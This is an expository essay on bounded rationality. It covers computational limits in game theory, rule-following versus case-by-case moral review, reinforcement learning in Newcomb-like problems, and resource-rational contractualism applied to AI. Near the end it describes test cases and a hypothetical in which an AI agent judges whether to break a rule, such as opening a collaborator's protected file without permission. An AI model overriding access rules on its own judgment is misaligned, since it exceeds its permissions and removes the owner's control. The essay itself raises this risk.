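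Punishing someone forever may hurt the punishers, which would make the threat empty. Halpern and colleagues address this in a second version, where punishments end after a while. Players also change keys often in this version, because for every public key some program happens to contain the matching secret, even if nobody knows how to find that program.

If P turned out to equal NP and someone had a practical method for solving NP problems, that method would break this encryption. But the encryption would no longer be needed, because the same method would find equilibria directly.

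### Opponents that no program can answer

An agent that already knows the other player's policy can ignore equilibria and look for its best response. Here too, the number of policies doesn't indicate how hard the search is. According to Halpern's survey, a prisoner's dilemma of $n$ rounds has $2^{2^n-1}$ possible policies, a number with 308 digits for ten rounds. But a tit-for-tat player is always in one of two states, about to cooperate or about to defect, so an agent facing one can use backward induction on those two states, which takes about 20 small calculations for ten rounds.

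In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, an opponent can follow a program to which no program is a best response. *Computable Strategies for Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Knoblauch, 1994) proves this for players who care about their long-run average payoff. A simplified version of the argument uses the usual payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1.

All possible computer programs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The opponent cooperates at first and treats rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on as tests. In test $k$, the agent must not make the move that program $k$ outputs when given the number $k$. The opponent checks this by running the programs in the background for longer and longer. If it catches the agent making a forbidden move, or defecting in a round that isn't a test, it defects for ever.

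A policy that passes every test exists. It is an infinite list containing the opposite of each program's output, with any entry for programs that never finish. This policy earns an average of 3 per round because tests become too rare to affect the average.

Whatever program plays for the agent, somebody could write another program that takes a number $k$, simulates the whole game up to test $k$ and outputs the agent's move in that test. This second program also has a number, say $m$. In test $m$, the agent makes the move that program $m$ outputs when given $m$, which is forbidden. The opponent eventually finds out, if it hasn't already caught the agent, and the agent's average falls to 1 or less.

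Zame and Nachbar (1996), in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, proved that best responses can also be uncomputable when players discount the future. Uncomputability matters much less in that case, because an agent can ignore the distant future. With a discount factor of 0.9, everything after round 100 is worth at most about 0.001 in total, so an agent with enough time can plan the first 100 rounds by brute force and lose almost nothing by ignoring the rest. With average payoffs there is no such remedy, and Lance Fortnow and Duke Whang showed that even an opponent whose program runs quickly can rule out every nearly best response.

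These opponents are strange, but they can occur in ordinary games. Dargaj and Simonsen (2020), in *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games*, show that for average payoffs the problem can arise in any two-player game where a player can sometimes earn more than the opponent could hold them to. It doesn't arise in rock-paper-scissors, because an agent that knows the opponent's program can run it to find the next move and then beat that move, and no opponent can offer anything better than a win.

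### Too little memory to cheat

Limits on computation can also make an agent better off. In a prisoner's dilemma of exactly ten rounds, backward induction leads both players to defect throughout. But suppose each player must choose a finite automaton at the start and let it play. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Its state determines its move, and the other player's move determines its next state.

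Grim trigger needs two states. The only profitable way to deviate from it is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, which takes a machine with ten states to count the rounds. A machine with nine states must first defect by the ninth round or not at all. Defecting in the ninth round earns 5 + 1 over the last two rounds, the same total as the 3 + 3 from cooperating. So if neither player can use more than nine states, both playing grim trigger is an equilibrium, and each earns 30 instead of 10.

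Players can still cooperate in equilibrium when their machines have enough states to count the rounds. *Bounded Complexity Justifies Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Neyman, 1985) showed roughly that if the number of states lies between $n^{1/k}$ and $n^k$ in a game of $n$ rounds, some equilibrium gives each player an average payoff above $3 - 1/k$. Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis extended this in 1994, showing that in long enough games an average payoff above $3-\varepsilon$ is possible if at least one player has fewer than $2^{cn}$ states, where $c = \varepsilon/(12(1+\varepsilon))$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 10,000 rounds, that limit is about $6 \times 10^{22}$ states. If both players have at least $2^{n-1}$ states, they defect in every round of any equilibrium.

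In the proof, as Yue and Mengrui outline it in *On Complexity as Bounded Rationality*, the players first make each other memorise something, then cooperate, and from time to time prove that they still remember it. Any lapse leads to permanent defection. Remembering takes up the states a machine would need to count down to the end of the game. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* objects that such elaborate patterns collapse if there is any noise, and a slightly larger machine can also do better against them.

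These players still maximise utility, but they do it once, when they pick their machines. A player who could choose again before the last round would defect. A small memory therefore works as a commitment, and it helps only because the other player knows about it.

### Committing first

The employer can do better than the daily equilibrium by announcing a policy and sticking to it. If the employer commits to inspecting half the time, the employee is indifferent between working and shirking. At 51%, the employee strictly prefers to work, and the employer gets 0.49 × 6 + 0.51 × 4 = 4.98, compared with 3 in equilibrium. The commitment has to be real, since inspecting an employee who is working lowers the employer's payoff by 2.

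Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2006 that finding the best commitment is easy in ordinary two-player games. For each act the follower might choose, a linear program finds the best probabilities for the leader's acts that make the follower's act a best response. The leader then picks the best of these solutions. If the follower has 100 acts, this takes 100 linear programs, which *Commitment to Correlated Strategies* shows how to merge into one. Finding the best commitment is easier than finding an equilibrium because the leader's policy does not have to be a best response.

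This stops being true when the leader doesn't know what the follower wants. Suppose some employees are less bothered by being caught, and get 1 instead of 0 for shirking under inspection. They work only if the employer inspects at least two thirds of the time. Inspecting that often makes everybody work and is worth 4.67 to the employer (if employees work when indifferent). Inspecting half the time is worth 5 with the original employees but only 1 with the others, so it is the better commitment only if fewer than one employee in twelve is less bothered by being caught.

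An employer who has only one probability to choose can check the few points where some type changes its behaviour. If there are many ways to inspect, the employer may have to consider every combination of responses, and 30 types with two possible acts each have over a billion combinations. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that finding the best commitment in this case is NP-hard. According to *Generalized Principal-Agency* (2022), getting anywhere near the best commitment is also NP-hard. Unless P equals NP, no fast method can guarantee even a hundredth of the best value once there are enough types.

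More powerful commitments can be easier to optimise. In *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024) consider a leader who can also promise payments that depend on the outcome and send the followers signals about what she will do. When the leader knows what the followers want, her best commitment is quick to compute for any number of followers.

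### Two agents that predict each other

In Newcomb's problem only the being makes predictions. Suppose the agent can predict too, and follows the rule "work out what the being predicted, then do the opposite". If both predicted correctly, the agent's choice would have to match the being's prediction and also be the opposite of it. That is impossible, so at least one of them must make a mistake or never finish, however much computing power they have.

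Running time alone causes the same problem. If the being predicts the agent by running the agent's whole program, and that program in turn runs the being's, each program would need more steps than the other, which is impossible.

One side can still predict the other if it has enough extra memory. Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* describes results by Elchanan Ben-Porath on matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if both choose the same side of a coin and the other wins if they choose different sides. Suppose a player picks a random sequence of 20 choices and repeats it for ever, which takes 20 states. An opponent that records the sequence can win every round from the 21st onwards. But there are about a million possible sequences, so recording which one was played takes about a million states. An exponentially larger machine can therefore exploit the smaller one completely,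 while the benefit of a much smaller advantage disappears as the machines grow.

Randomising also removes the contradiction. The employer and employee can each know that the other will toss a fair coin, as long as neither can foresee how it will land. But finding mutually consistent probabilities means finding an equilibrium, so the PPAD-hard problem returns. Nachbar found a related conflict in repeated games, where players trying to learn each other's policies may be unable to predict well and respond optimally at the same time.

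The problem is easier for agents that want to agree. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2019) proposes a program for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates outright with a small probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise simulates the other program playing against it and copies the result. When two such programs play each other, their simulations are nested, but each layer has a chance $\varepsilon$ of ending the chain. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the chain has 20 layers on average. The last layer cooperates and every layer above copies it, so both programs always cooperate. Against a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program defects 95% of the time.

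### Hard problems that are often easy

These hardness proofs, like the results for a single agent, concern worst cases, and a method that fails on some games may still work on most. In 1964, Carlton Lemke and Joseph Howson published a method for finding equilibria in two-player games that often works well, although it can take exponentially many steps. Even for repeated games with three or more players, Berker and Conitzer note that a 2013 algorithm by Garrett Andersen and Conitzer is often fast in practice.

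Berker and Conitzer's problem is hard in general but has easy instances. In their games with restarts, the hazing period has to reduce a player's payoff enough to deter serial defectors, but any further reduction is waste. Suppose each round of hazing can reduce the payoff by 6, 10 or 15, the total reduction must be at least 23, and nobody is tempted to cheat during the hazing. The best plan is four rounds at 6, for a total of 24, since no combination makes exactly 23. Finding the best plan resembles making change with awkward coins, and it is NP-hard in general. But a computer can solve it by working up through the possible totals, which is quick unless the payoffs are enormous numbers.

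Conitzer (2026), in *Open problem*, discusses games in which a defender protects some of a set of targets and an attacker with unknown preferences chooses one to attack. With 10 guards and 50 targets, the defender has about 10 billion ways to place the guards. Finding the best commitment is usually easier than finding an equilibrium, but in these games the reverse seems to be true. Finding the best commitment is NP-hard, while nobody knows how hard it is to find an equilibrium. Conitzer and colleagues have a method that seems fast, but they can't prove that it always is. Conitzer also cites a 2026 paper by the AI model ChatGPT-6 Astra on whether it matters which equilibrium the method finds. It appears that in typical games of this kind, the defender can follow a policy from one equilibrium and the attacker a policy from another, and the two will still be in equilibrium.

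## What agents with limited computation can do

An agent that can't compute its best policy still has to act. It can follow simple rules, learn from its own results, settle on a policy before thinking very hard, or act as if it had made an agreement that it has no time to negotiate. These methods all save computation, but they often move the difficulty to another part of the problem.

### Rules with occasional review

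In *Moral Conflicts* (1978), the philosopher R. M. Hare imagined two extreme characters. The archangel has superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses, so he can work out the best act in any situation at once. The prole can't think critically and depends on principles learnt from other people. Everyone else is in between, so Hare proposed two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles, such as keeping promises. At the critical level, when they have the time and ability, they decide which principles to have and what to do when two of them conflict.

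The principles have to be simple enough for people to learn and to apply to situations that are never exactly alike. Hare compares someone without such principles to a driver who has to work out from scratch, at every moment, what to do with the steering wheel and the brake. The best principles lead people to act as nearly as possible as the archangel would. People should judge principles by the situations they are likely to meet, not by the unusual ones that novelists and philosophers invent. If seat belts reduce the risk of injury in 95% of severe collisions and increase it in 5%, it makes sense to wear one every time.

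J. J. C. Smart, who defends utilitarianism in his half of *Utilitarianism* (Smart and Williams 1973), famously objects to rule utilitarianism. Its supporters presumably value rules because rules make people happier. Smart thinks it is "rule worship" for them to keep a rule when they know that breaking it would do more good. They might reply that keeping the rule is usually best, but this is not one of the usual cases. Nor is it enough that everyone obeying would be better than everyone disobeying, because some people can obey while others don't.

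The seat-belt example doesn't answer Smart's objection, which is about someone who knows they are facing an exception. Drivers don't know in advance whether a collision will be one of the 5%, so they never have a good reason to unbuckle.

But Smart also gives a good reason to distrust such knowledge. Suppose someone has informally promised to take one job and then gets a chance at a better-paid one. They can easily underestimate the harm of breaking the promise and overestimate the good they would do in the second job. Hare calls this "cooking" one's thinking. Both philosophers accept that a person who might be biased can do better by sticking to the rule. Smart also has no objection to acting from habit, since someone about to rescue a drowning man has no time to wonder whether the man is a dangerous criminal.

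Smart and Hare differ about how firmly people should hold their rules. Smart treats rules as rules of thumb, to use when there is no time to think or when thinking isn't worth the trouble. Hare rejects the phrase because nobody feels guilty about breaking a rule of thumb. In one of his examples, a traveller lies to the guards while smuggling a woman out of East Berlin. He is sure that he ought to lie, but he feels guilty, and Hare thinks he would be a worse person if he felt no guilt. Such guilt is useful because it discourages people from making exceptions for weak reasons.

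An agent who reopens every case loses most of the benefit of having a rule. To find out that today's promise is an ordinary one, they have to do the thinking the rule was supposed to save. People who know that every promise is open to review also have less reason to rely on any of them, which is the expectation effect Harsanyi described. Occasional review avoids these problems only if the agent can tell, without much thought, when to review. Hare declined to say when that is. He thought the answer depended on how far each person could trust their own powers, which isn't a philosophical question.

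### When to allow exceptions

A short calculation shows what the answer depends on. Let $g$ be the share of cases that are genuine exceptions, $h$ the share of those that the agent recognises, and $f$ the share of ordinary cases that the agent mistakes for exceptions. Breaking the rule gains $b$ in a genuine exception and loses $c$ in an ordinary case, and thinking a case through costs $k$. Reviewing every case is better than always keeping the rule if

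$$g\,h\,b > (1-g)\,f\,c + k.$$

Suppose that 5 promises in 100 are exceptions, where breaking the promise does 10 units more good than keeping it. In the other 95, breaking it does 4 units less good. An agent who reviews each promise recognises 80% of the exceptions but mistakes 10% of the ordinary promises for exceptions. They therefore break 4 promises rightly and 9.5 wrongly, gaining 40 units and losing 38. If each review also reduces the good done by half a unit, the agent does 48 units less good overall than if they had kept every promise without review.

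When this agent concludes that a promise is an exception, they are right only 30% of the time, barely above the 29% (4/14) chance at which breaking a promise becomes worthwhile. If self-interest leads them to mistake 30% of ordinary promises for exceptions, they are right only 12% of the time. That is well below the threshold, so refusing to act on their own conclusions isn't rule worship.

Suppose a warning sign, such as a conflict between two principles or unusually high stakes, is present in 4 of the 5 genuine exceptions and 6 of the 95 ordinary cases. If reviews are as accurate as before, the results for 100 promises are as follows.

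| Policy | Promises broken | Gain over keeping every promise |
|---|---|---|
| Review every promise | 13.5 | −48 |
| Break a promise whenever the sign is present | 10 | 16 |
| Review a promise only when the sign is present | 3.8 | 24.6 |
| Break exactly the right promises, like the archangel | 5 | 50 |

The table leaves out the effect on trust. The farmer's neighbour gives up 9 units to help with the harvest in return for a promise worth 10, so they need the farmer to keep promises more than 90% of the time. The neighbour therefore helps a farmer who reviews only when the sign is present, and so keeps 96.2% of promises, but not a farmer who reviews every promise and keeps 86.5%.

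The sign has to be something, like the runner's fever, that the agent can't easily talk themselves into seeing. If they talk themselves into seeing it in half of the ordinary cases, the gain of 24.6 becomes a loss of about 13.

### Finding good rules is hard too

*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) examines consequentialist, rule-based and learned moral choice and finds computationally hard problems in all three. This weakens the argument that an agent with limited computing power should follow rules because doing so is quicker than calculating consequences.

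He introduces the subject with a salad bar. Taking every ingredient that tastes good by itself is quick, but it can result in sun-dried tomatoes on top of pineapple. Someone who could imagine one salad a second would need 34 years to be sure of finding the best combination of 30 ingredients. A consequentialist has the same problem when the effects of one act depend on the others. Ten possible acts can form 1,023 combinations, or 9,864,100 plans if the order matters too. These figures leave out the work of predicting each plan's consequences. Calculating probabilities in a large network of causes is NP-hard in general, even approximately.

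Someone who follows a stored rule may need only one step to look up the answer, but they have to recognise that the rule applies, and somebody must already have found a rule that gives the right answer in every such case. For example, an agent can apply the Golden Rule quickly by checking whether they would like to be treated the same way, but a judge who reasoned like this could never send anyone to prison. Consulting everyone else's preferences instead would take 80 billion checks, assuming two possible acts, five preferences per person and eight billion people. A computer can manage that, but nobody has the list of preferences.

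If everyone is supposed to follow the rules, the rules should also form an equilibrium, which may be hard to compute. A shared signal can make this easier. For example, drivers at a junction who can all see the traffic lights have no reason to ignore them. Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium. According to Stenseke, computers can find one quickly in many kinds of large game. Finding the one with the highest total payoff is NP-hard in nearly all of those games.

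Learning has similar problems. An agent that has learnt what to do in a situation can respond at once when it meets that situation again, but the training may take a very long time. In the worst case, an agent that starts with no knowledge of its surroundings needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of situations to reach its goal even once. It may also have to learn from mistakes that are too serious to allow.

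Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. This is a fairly modest conclusion, since nobody expects people to be perfect either. His more useful point is that a rule is fast to apply because somebody has already done the thinking, or because its followers rely on what he calls "optimistic conservatism", the hope that a rule that has lasted is a good one.

Working out a rule in advance can still take much less work than deliberating about each decision. A committee that spends 1,000 hours on a rule spends 36 seconds per use if people use the rule 100,000 times, but ten hours per use if circumstances change and the rule becomes obsolete after 100 uses.

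### Learning from one's own results

Many computer programs use value-based learning, which means they keep an estimate of how well each act has worked and mostly choose the act with the highest estimate. This takes little computation because the program doesn't need to compare whole policies or understand why an act works. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), studied what happens when rewards depend on the program's policy as well as its acts.

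In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability $r$ that the program will take only Box 2, and fills Box 2 with that probability. A full Box 2 is worth 10, and the other box adds 5. On average, one-boxing therefore yields $10r$ and two-boxing yields $10r + 5$.

A program that takes one box 90% of the time gets an average of 9 when it does so and 14 when it takes both. It therefore estimates that taking both is better, and does so more often. This lowers both averages, but the average for taking both stays 5 higher. The program ends up taking both boxes and getting 5 each time, although always taking one box would earn it 10.

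Bell and colleagues prove a general result about programs like this. Suppose a program comes to choose only the acts with the highest estimates, and its estimates become accurate if its policy settles down. Then it can settle only on a policy where every act it takes is the best one given that policy. Philosophers call such policies ratifiable. Always taking one box isn't ratifiable, because a program with that policy would get 15 by taking both just once, so more experience won't lead the program to settle on it.

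The result depends on the predictor responding to the policy. If the predictor instead predicted each individual choice with a fixed accuracy, the box would usually be full when the program one-boxed, and the program could learn to one-box in the ordinary way.

For a more practical example, suppose a company has its self-driving car drive carefully on some days and aggressively on others, chosen at random. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, so they treat the car the same way on both, and careful driving looks better. But once careful cars are common, people learn that they can safely cut in front of them. Journeys take longer and some of the safety benefit disappears. The company measured the effect of driving carefully for a day while other drivers' expectations stayed the same, not the effect of being known for always driving carefully.

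Some programs never settle on a policy. In a problem called Death in Damascus, the agent must spend tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo, and dies if Death is in the same city. Death can predict the agent's policy but not how a random choice will turn out. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best one, is to choose each city with equal probability. A program that nearly always takes the act with the highest estimated value can't choose evenly, so it never settles. A program that shifts its probabilities more gradually can do better. In a variant where meeting Death in Aleppo is less bad, the best policy is to go there two thirds of the time, and such a program reliably learnt this if it reduced its experimentation slowly enough.

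A learner could avoid the trap by estimating the value of whole policies, keeping each one long enough for others to respond. But a car with ten yes-or-no settings has 1,024 policies, and trying each for a week would take nearly 20 years. Bell and colleagues mention methods that learn to predict a policy's value from the policy itself, but it was still unclear whether these would be practical here.

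### Choosing a policy before thinking further

An agent that reasons well can also do badly in Newcomb's problem by working out too much before it chooses. Suppose the predictor has a small computer but understands how the agent makes decisions, while the agent has a much larger computer and can work out exactly what the predictor did. The agent then chooses as if the boxes were transparent and takes both. The predictor expects this, so it leaves Box 2 empty.

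In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski (2017) proposes that the agent think briefly, choose a policy, and then think for much longer. The policy is a program that takes the agent's later beliefs as input and returns an act. In ordinary situations, it can return the act that looks best given those beliefs. The agent reasons with a logical inductor, a procedure that gives probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't yet proved and improves them the longer it runs. If the agent has time for $n$ steps in all, it might choose its policy after only $\log n$ steps, which is about 20 when $n$ is a million.

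In Omega's game with a distant digit of $\pi$, suppose the agent needs an hour to calculate the digit. If it chooses its policy after a minute, it still gives even and odd equal chances, so paying when asked has an expected value of $4,950. When it later calculates that the digit is odd, it follows that policy and pays the $100. If it had waited two hours to choose a policy, it would have known the digit was odd and refused to pay. Under this method, then, an updateless agent's prior should contain the mathematical truths that it can work out before the stopping point.

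The agent no longer has to plan separately for everything it might discover, but it has to decide when to stop. If it stops too early, its beliefs may be too crude to tell whether Omega or No-mega is more likely to appear. If it stops too late, it already knows the facts it needed to ignore. Demski has no principle for choosing when to stop and calls the method "just a dirty trick".

In the comments on the essay, Richard Ngo suggested adding an even earlier stage to decide how to use the first one. Martín Soto replied that extra stages protect better against learning too much, but also leave important decisions to a stage that knows very little. Soto thinks no general solution is possible, because an agent can't know which facts it should ignore without having thought about them, unless it happens to start with the right prior. This seems right, though an agent that usually faces the same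 kinds of problem might find a stopping point that works well for them.

The method fails on some problems no matter where the agent stops. In Troll Bridge, staying put is worth 5 and crossing a bridge safely is worth 10. If the agent crosses only because it is trying random actions to learn about them, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. Suppose the agent could prove that crossing leads to 0. It would then never cross on purpose, so if it did cross, it would be experimenting, and the troll would blow up the bridge. So if the agent could prove that crossing leads to 0, crossing would lead to 0. By a result in logic called Löb's theorem, an agent that can follow this argument can prove that crossing leads to 0, so it stays put and gets 5. Stopping early only delays this, because the first stage gets longer as $n$ grows and will eventually be long enough for the agent to find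 the proof.

### Approximating an agreement

When people want different things, they have to find an arrangement that everyone can accept. *Resource-rational contractualism* (Levine, Chater and colleagues, 2023) starts from the idea that the best moral judgments are those that rational people would agree on if they bargained. Negotiating every decision would take far too long, so people use quicker methods that usually give similar results.

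*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) applies the theory to AI systems. It arranges the methods by how much of the bargaining actually happens and by what the bargaining covers.

| | Real negotiation | Simulated negotiation | Stored result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single case | The people affected meet and bargain | Imagine what they would agree to | Follow a precedent |
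| The weight of each person's welfare | Health bodies negotiate over priorities | Work out how much weight an act would seem to give each person | Use weights that people have already agreed on |
| A rule for many cases | A legislature debates a law | Ask what would happen if everyone felt free to do it | Follow the rule |

The effort generally falls from the top left of the table to the bottom right, and so does the accuracy. To choose among the methods, Levine, Franklin and colleagues propose a formula. Let $x_m$ be the arrangement that method $m$ produces, $\Delta u_i(x_m)$ person $i$'s gain from it compared with no cooperation, and $C(m,x_m)$ the cost of using the method. The agent should choose the method that achieves

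$$\max_m E\left[\prod_i \Delta u_i(x_m) - C(m,x_m)\right].$$

The product of the gains comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining, in which the ideal agreement maximises this product. But subtracting a cost from it makes the result depend on the units of measurement. Suppose a rule gives two people gains of 2 and 2, and a simulated negotiation would improve these to 2 and 3 at a cost of 3. The product rises from 4 to 6, so the negotiation isn't worth it. In units half the size, the product rises from 16 to 24 at a cost of 6, so the negotiation is worth it, although only the units have changed. Taking the square root of the product would solve this problem for two people whose gains and costs are all in the same units. Levine, Franklin and colleagues offer the formula as only one way to make the idea precise.

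There is some evidence that people choose among methods roughly as the theory predicts. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Resource rational moral judgment*, found that as the stakes of a dilemma rose, more people used a method that took more effort instead of following a general rule. The evidence for language models was mixed. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) argues that people's preferences among kinds of judgment and their persistent habitual responses also affect which method they use. Lloyd, in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, objects that the theory can't easily explain moral judgments about animals or people who don't yet exist, because neither can take part in a negotiation and somebody has to decide how strongly to bargain for them.

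Levine, Franklin and colleagues wrote 240 cases to test AI systems. In one, an AI agent must decide whether to open a protected file belonging to a research collaborator it can't contact. In half the cases, breaking a rule would benefit everyone involved, including the person the rule protects, who would therefore agree to it. In the other half, it would bring only a small benefit to the rule-breaker. They gave each of four language models four kinds of instruction.

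- With instructions to apply rules, the models wrote little. They were nearly always right in the easy cases but often wrong in the hard ones.
- With instructions to simulate a negotiation, they were nearly always right in both, but wrote the most.
- With instructions to choose a method according to how unusual the case was and how much was at stake, they mostly used rules for the easy cases and negotiation for the hard ones. Their accuracy and the amount they wrote fell in between.
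- With no guidance, they gave a bare answer and did reasonably well, though noticeably worse in the hard cases.

Choosing a method helped the smallest model, OpenAI's o4-mini, the most. The experiment shows that a simple instruction can make a model save its effort for the cases that need it. The experiment is weaker evidence that negotiation leads to better moral decisions, because the researchers set the correct answers by asking what the people involved would agree to. Hard cases were also much more common than they probably are in practice. If only one case in 100 were hard, following the rules would give the right answer about 99% of the time. The main danger would then be mistaking ordinary cases for exceptions, as with the promises. An AI agent deciding whether to open a file is also in a poor position to judge if the owner would mind.

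An agent that understands why a rule exists can sometimes recognise a genuine exception more easily. Levine, Franklin and colleagues describe a New Year's Eve party in a town that bans noise after 10 p.m. All the neighbours have agreed to the party. A police officer who doesn't know this would reasonably stop it, whereas an AI system that knew could let it continue. But the system would have to check that everyone had agreed, which takes time. If it took the host's word for it, hosts would soon learn to claim that their neighbours had agreed even when they hadn't.
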